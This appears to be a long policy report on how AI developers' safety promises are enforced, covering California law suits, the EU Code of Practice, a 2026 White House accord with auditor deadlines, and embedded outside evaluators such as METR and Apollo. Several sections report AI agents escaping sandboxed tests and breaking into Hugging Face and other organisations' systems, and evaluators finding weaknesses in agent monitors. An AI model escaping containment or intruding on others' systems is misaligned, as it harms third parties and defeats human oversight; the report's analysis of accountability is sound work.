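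The duty to follow the framework might still support a case under SB 53. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. The agents got out anyway. But a safeguard can fail even when a company has installed it as promised, so an SB 53 case would have to show that OpenAI broke its promise, not just that the safeguard failed.

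The older laws also let Bonta ask for more than a fine, which is all SB 53 provides for. In the November suit, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The investigation had already produced information that no tracker could have obtained. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But even an official with subpoena power may have to go to court to get answers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall", answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively.

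### Deceptive-practices law

Bonta's case depends partly on the principle, much older than AI regulation, that a business may not mislead the public about what it sells or how it operates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this principle nationally, and state attorneys general enforce state versions of it. They do not need an AI safety law to do this, and they can use a company's statements wherever it made them, including in a voluntary pledge.

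On 14 October 2026 the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*. The demands are part of a broader investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that the investigation accelerated in the same weeks that companies began adopting the 2026 accord.

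In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks from ChatGPT's users, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The alleged harms include suicides, mass shootings and addiction among children. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users.

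Most of these cases are about ordinary customers, and a win for Florida would do little to settle whether a company must test for biological weapons before a release. But it would establish that an assurance of safety can count as a sales claim, which makes the company liable if it is false.

Deception law is limited as a way to enforce pledges because it punishes companies for creating false beliefs, and a company that openly abandons a pledge does not create one. A regulator would struggle to call Anthropic's publicly announced retreat from its pause promise deceptive, unless it could show that Anthropic never intended to keep the promise. It could much more easily pursue a company that falsely claimed to monitor its experiments constantly.

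### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave California another way to obtain a promise. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to give its business a more conventional corporate form, which could lead to a public share sale. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the change. After investigating for a year and a half, California Attorney General Bonta secured concessions meant to ensure, among other things, that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

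Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum in October 2025. Under its terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company. The Foundation had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It also had to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. As the other party to the memorandum, the attorney general is the natural person to enforce it, and outsiders can only urge his office to act.

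A year later, critics graded the results in *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics called the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. But anyone could verify that OpenAI had met its commitment on time.

It is less clear whether the safety committee has proper resources. The critics doubt it, noting that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. They campaign against the restructuring, so their grades deserve some caution. But the memorandum's wording would make the question hard for anyone to answer, because it is unclear how many staff a safety committee needs to be properly staffed.

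The attorney general's bargaining power was also greatest before the deal. After OpenAI restructured, Bonta could no longer withhold consent and had to rely on the threat of litigation. The November suit names the Foundation as a defendant, but its first page cites the same two statutes for the Foundation as for the company.

### The EU's Code of Practice

In Europe, the legal duty came before the companies' promises. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and signers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared but remained bound by the Act.

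A signer writes its own safety framework, much as companies do in California. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the one it maintains for the EU. But the European Commission can judge whether a company's measures satisfy the Act, and following a framework that is too weak to satisfy it is not a defence. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53 to object that a promise is too modest.

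Only the Commission enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption exempts such testing. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

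### Do companies promise less once promises bind them?

SB 53 exposes companies to more legal risk the more precise their promises are, which gives careful lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording unless something else rules it out. Because xAI had set a numerical limit on dishonesty, outsiders could identify a release that seemed to break it. If a developer covered by SB 53 broke such a limit today, the attorney general would have a strong case. A developer that had promised only to keep dishonesty at "acceptable levels" would face much less risk.

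OpenAI's conduct fits this worry. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that bound the company. Three months later OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework instead, and described it as meeting the "baseline legal requirements" of various laws. It said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. If that arrangement holds up in court, OpenAI could break the more ambitious promises in the Preparedness Framework without automatically violating its SB 53 framework, though it still could not make misleading statements about them.

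The binding document is also heavily hedged. OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts' views, and risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" that risk, and OpenAI decides what both phrases mean. The company's legal department oversees changes to the text.

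None of this proves that the law caused the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness in the 2025 frameworks, before anyone could be fined for breaking one. Google DeepMind already had its escape clause by then. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave reasons other than the law. OpenAI had another motive for writing a new document in May, because the Commission's powers were due to begin in August and the same text serves both jurisdictions.

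The new framework also contains promises that the old one lacked. According to the Midas Project, it added loss of control as a category, which is why the group could complain that the system cards left it out. Where the law or the Code is specific, OpenAI's wording is specific too. OpenAI will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, and reassess the framework at least every 12 months. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether to update its report on their risks. It hedges mostly where it has discretion, which includes which outsiders to consult, how to measure loss of control, and how much risk to accept.

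That pattern comes from only one company. A better test would be to grade the same developers' frameworks again on SaferAI's 65 criteria, now that breaches can cost money. Still, the pattern suggests that the remedy for vague promises is to write more of their content into law, at least where regulators know what to ask for.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the original bill. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might be partly sincere but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A stricter law would bind OpenAI's rivals too, unlike a stricter framework of its own.

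OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, as defined by OpenAI. The Next Web reported that the definition would cover conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that broke into another company's servers might not count if no confidential information was at risk.

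## The September 2026 White House accord and its auditors

OpenAI responded to the break-in at Hugging Face with its proposal to California, and the White House responded with another voluntary pledge. Unlike the 2023 commitments, this pledge included a promise by each company to have an outsider check whether its safety controls worked.

### What led to the accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic then described four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar testing incident. Several developers were by then calling for slower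 frontier development, most loudly Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

On 29 September, the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary of the report, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who could see the danger, but nobody who would listen to them and could make the executives act on their warning.

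### What the six companies promised

The White House published the document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. President Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

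The text fills one page, and the signatures fill another. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
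2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but they committed to the measures without waiting for legislation. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House did not announce a way to enforce it.

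Most of these promises concern arrangements inside the company. The clause about hacking is an exception, because the victim of a break-in may notice it without the developer's help. Three of the six signers had recently had such incidents, but the accord leaves open whether another would breach the promise or merely show that a control had failed.

### What "morally binding" meant

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In practice, "morally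 binding" seems to have meant that the companies ought to keep their word and that the government had no plan to penalise them if they didn't.

Trump also gave a practical reason for leaving oversight to the companies. The models were "very complex", he said, and it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This argument is at odds with the accord, whose third layer depends on an outsider doing that. If someone used a model for harm, Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI or the CIA to catch them. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. Two weeks later, the Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

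A Newsweek commentary mocked the phrase, arguing that morality was perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The line is good, but the argument is weak. The Helsinki promises also rested partly on moral responsibility, and they later gained some force because the signers had to meet every few years and face one another's questions. The weakness of the 2026 accord at its signing was that the companies had no such meetings scheduled.

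The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The companies had their appointment with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, a little over two months later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published the dates that came out of the meeting. The list of companies was the same as in September, except that it named SpaceX in place of xAI.

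| Deadline | Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team, and existing staff might qualify |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because the promise is to make an announcement |
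| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Only if the company reports the meeting, and a company that missed the date could say it had aimed to meet it |

Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. This order may make sense, since an experienced auditor could advise on what to measure, but an auditor who helps write the standards is then judging its own work. The board committee may meet in January to review compliance with standards that are a few days old. It will probably do so without an external audit, because the companies did not agree on a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet all five deadlines before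 any outsider had tested its controls.

The wording about the internal team has also become looser. In September, the second layer was a team that checks the controls. A team that "monitors model safety" could be the same people who run the controls. If a company counts those people as the second layer, it loses the separate check that the accord was meant to provide.

Even so, the dates are an improvement. In 2023 the White House set no dates, even for a progress report. Now anyone can check in the first week of January whether all six companies have published their roadmaps, and the White House has put its name to the timetable, so a missed date would embarrass the administration as well as the company. But the chocolate companies' dates were just as public, and the politicians who had negotiated them agreed to a later date each time the companies missed one.

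### Who sets the standard, and who checks the auditor

In financial auditing, one body decides how auditors should assess a company's accounts, and an independent, certified professional then applies those rules, according to *financial assurance* by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The auditor reviews claims that the company's managers have certified, and examines both the figures and the controls behind them.

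Under the accord, the companies set the standards. Each will have its own internal minimum by the end of January, and all six will develop shared standards at their regular meetings. This resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after 2005, whose auditors checked management systems rather than results. The accord is better in one respect, since its auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work and not merely whether they exist. But auditors still need an agreed definition of "working". Without one, a monitoring system that catches nine out of ten attempts by a model to reach the internet could pass at one company and fail at another.

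Audits can also differ in what they cover. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes risks at three levels. Model risks include dangerous abilities and whether the company's tests for them are valid. System risks involve access controls, logging and the protection of model weights, among other things. Governance risks include matters such as who can stop a release. A conventional security firm could audit access controls and logging thoroughly and issue a clean report without checking whether the model tests were valid. The same paper describes options for staffing the internal audit, from fully in-house to fully outsourced. If a developer outsourced its second layer to the firm it had hired for the third, the accord would provide only one check instead of two.

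#### Nobody accredits the auditors

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, made the fullest criticism of this part of the accord. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) notes that the signers did not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. In Desai's example, an assessment firm accepts a narrow scope, does its tests and reports favourably. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the biggest risks fell outside the scope. If the firm had also helped to design the controls, there would be even more reason to doubt its report.

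Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and an independent review of the assessors' quality. The qualifications are hard to specify because people who test models understand how a model might evade its controls, while professional auditors know how to weigh evidence and examine a company's governance. Desai accepts that neither skill is enough by itself. One new product combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The accord's auditors may be able to use a similar approach, but they would also have to judge controls against biological and chemical threats.

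Another professional auditor made a commercial argument for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Without rules, a developer can shop around for a cheap and lenient firm, and careful firms lose the work. A credible market for audits would protect those firms as well as the public.

Both critics earn their living from such audits, and Schellman sells the accredited kind. Strict accreditation would bring established firms more business and might shut out small research groups that know far more about frontier models. That is a good reason to be careful about requiring it, but it does not much affect the critics' account of the problem, which anyone can confirm by reading a one-page document.

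#### Who pays, who reads the report and what happens next

Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The arrangement could still work, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, whereas nobody inspects the AI auditors. The common audit fund that the Brennan Center proposed for election pledges would address the problem more directly.

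The auditor's report goes to the board committee, which has more power than a safety team because directors can overrule a chief executive. Such a committee might have made a difference at OpenAI if the staff warnings had reached it in time. Directors may be less willing to overrule a founder who controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Customers, researchers and the task force have no promised right to see the report. Desai thinks regulators and customers should be able to learn an audit's scope, limits and main findings. Otherwise they will know that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor was satisfied.

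The accord sets no fixed consequence for a bad finding. The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem, but the signers did not promise to delay a release until then or to finish the repair by a set date. In Desai's version of one such case, an auditor finds a serious security flaw in a model and the developer disputes it. The auditor has to stand by the evidence, and the developer then decides whether to test further, fix the flaw or restrict the release. An auditor who loses the argument can resign. A company listed in the United States must disclose the resignation of its financial auditor, but the accord has no equivalent rule for safety auditors, so the public might never hear of a resignation.

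The law may impose a consequence that the accord does not. If a developer assured the public that its controls were strong while it held a critical audit report, a state attorney general could use the report in a deception case as evidence of what the company knew. This risk gives developers a reason to fix what auditors find, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep audits narrow and mildly worded.

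### Is an accord without penalties worth having?

Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Cato is a libertarian institute that welcomes self-regulation, so the reservation is more informative than the praise.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach, telling NPR that the only way to reduce the harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a fundamental change in the race between developers. Companies take lawsuits seriously. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over Hugging Face under a California law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI is responsible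 even though its models acted autonomously.

The word "only" is too strong, since audits and liability can support each other. A court usually acts after someone has been harmed, and it needs evidence of what the company did beforehand, which a competent audit would provide. A pledge also has some merit while the technology moves this fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles in a House task force's earlier report.

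Pascal's argument about the race is better supported. None of the four layers would slow anyone down. A developer with excellent controls and a satisfied auditor could train its next model as fast as before, so the accord did not meet earlier calls for slower development. Amodei seemed to acknowledge this after the meeting, saying that ways to deal with the risks were "still under discussion".

### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

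| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider recognise a breach? | Often not: two careful scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the judgments | Yes for some of the dated steps, but not for "robust internal controls" |
| Could an outsider learn of it? | Only from what companies chose to publish | An auditor could, but the public still depends on company announcements |
| Who hears, and can they act? | Researchers with no powers, two years later | A board committee that can act, and a task force that has met the companies |
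| What does a breach cost? | Criticism | No stated penalty; perhaps a worse relationship with the White House |
| Can the promiser rewrite it? | One company could not edit the shared text, but could stop honouring it | The same, and each company also writes its own control standards |

The accord does better on the second and third questions, at least on paper, because outsiders are supposed to inspect the company and report to people with authority. It makes little progress on penalties. The administration could presumably create problems for a company that ignored the task force, but it has not tied any specific penalty to the accord, so companies can't weigh what they would risk.

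The 2026 promises also omit the earlier commitments to publish reports on new models, mark AI-generated content and reward outsiders who find flaws, and they cover fewer companies. The six signers include xAI, which did not sign in 2023, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which did.

### What to look for in 2027

A company that names an auditor on time will have kept a promise, but that will be weak evidence that the accord has force. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff would work inside the company, and OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors in November, so those two may have little left to do. The accord might have encouraged both arrangements, but the companies might also have made them anyway after a summer of break-ins, so Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are better tests of the accord.

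Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, offer a useful comparison that the 2023 researchers did not have. The two companies are subject to many of the same laws as the signers and share many of their customers. If they hire similar auditors on a similar timetable, the accord probably wasn't the reason the signers did. The accord looks more effective if the six signers submit to audits and these two do not, although eight companies are too few for anything like the statistical comparisons that economists made of chemical plants.

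Better evidence would be a signer acting against its immediate commercial interests. For example, a developer might postpone a release because its auditor was dissatisfied, or publish an unfavourable finding and then pay to fix the problem. If every report published in 2027 is favourable, readers will need to know what the audits covered to tell whether the developers had good controls or the auditors asked easy questions. An auditor's unexplained departure would be a bad sign.

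The task force's response to the first missed deadline will also show the other five companies whether the dates are serious. It could name the company and ask it to explain itself in public, tie some government business to compliance, or quietly agree to a new date.

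## Outside evaluators with access inside AI companies

Trackers depend on what companies publish, so the Midas Project could not settle its dispute with Google over Deep Think. An outsider needs access inside the company to see unpublished tests. A few research organisations began to get this access in 2026, most prominently METR, which also keeps the index of published safety frameworks.

### What evaluators can see from inside

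Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, according to its account of external testing. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but much less about how the developer trains it, monitors it or uses it internally. An evaluator embedded in the company can study those things too.

A tracker cannot grade a model that the public does not know exists, but an outside evaluator can examine one if the company grants access. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers).

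Evaluators can also test a company's defences by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks that spring testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Despite these weaknesses, both companies could have truthfully told a tracker that they monitored their agents.

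### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals.

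Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving outside evaluators access inside the company. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

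Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them. Some of that information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The public's trust in the evaluator is therefore very important, as METR's next report showed.

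### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. If models help build their successors, new dangers may appear faster than the company can prepare for them.

The work began on 12 August, two months before the October announcement, and ended on 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let them see scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using each one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased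 models.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise in score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

The answer was about 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, meaning Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

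The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

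Employees' own estimates were much higher. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. An employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run.

#### What Anthropic redacted

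The agreement for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information, so it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

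The missing evidence matters most for METR's forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Readers can dispute the estimate of 1.9 because the benchmark analysis is public, but they must take the judgment about bottlenecks largely on trust. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

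Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that says it wants the industry to slow down, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything important about its research.

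There is some reason to trust METR's reading of the hidden material, because its staff had not expected a large acceleration and the evidence seems to have changed their minds. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

#### What the August report left out

That day METR also published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had estimated in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold.

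METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative than calling it below two.

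The public sentence was defensible if read literally, because 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not learn from it how close the company thought it was to the threshold, or that it might already have crossed it. METR caught this because it could compare the two versions, which a tracker with only the public report could not have done.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

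### Did METR's reports change what Anthropic said?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the assessment separately, went further than the review. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic amended the securities filing for its planned share sale to say that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy lets the company base that conclusion on either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic based it on expected acceleration, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

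The timing suggests that METR had some influence. In August Anthropic had put itself below a factor of two, and METR had since suggested that roughly two would have been more informative. It would have been awkward to sell shares using a document that ignored METR's estimate. Companies can also be sued for misleading investors, so METR's findings gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to revisit the question.

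But Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion without METR. In its private August report, Anthropic already considered it plausible that it had passed a factor of two. Amodei was warning about the acceleration in September, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had also promised a new risk report every three to six months, so the next was due between November and February. Anthropic's stated reason also differed from METR's. METR thought that models already in use in July might have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic still did not concede this.

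METR most plausibly affected the timing of the announcement and made it harder for Anthropic to say nothing. Clearer evidence of METR's influence comes from earlier in the year. In May, METR found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

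Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company had dropped its general promise to pause in February, and its two remaining promises to delay applied only in particular competitive situations. It had to keep publishing risk reports whether or not it met the threshold. Publicly admitting that it had met the threshold might once have led to a pause, but by November the consequences for the company were much less serious.

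### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's plan on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors made them public.

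On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each organisation's work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
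| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal about problems in training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Independent findings, under the general terms |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | One report, on released models only |

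Transluce gave the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models. At least one is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about it, even if it turns out to be unusually deceptive. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose resources critics have questioned.

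*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot at OpenAI by a team of six from Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But OpenAI reportedly ignored warnings from its own staff before the Hugging Face break-in, and an evaluator who heard such a warning might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

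Delaying publication can be reasonable, because if an evaluator finds a way past OpenAI's monitoring, publishing it before OpenAI has fixed the flaw could help an attacker. But a delay could also leave a bad result unpublished until after a release, when it would be less useful.

#### Less than Altman promised

Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the September pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees about the access, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

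OpenAI compared its programme with the accord, the easier of its two promises because it does not ask for employee-level access. OpenAI has not yet kept the other promise, which Altman made. The pilot may still turn out to be a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

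In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the October terms, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be one because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away.

#### Withdrawing access

Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack a regulator's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can legally end METR's access. Even during the assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, although METR received more than it had expected. OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see anything beyond what they agreed.

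The evaluators respond to refusals by making them public. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. These rights make refusing access more embarrassing for a company, but they do not require it to provide the data.

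#### Money, friends and the next invitation

METR has protected itself better against financial pressure. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That also weakens the complaint about its size, though building an experienced staff takes time. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either.

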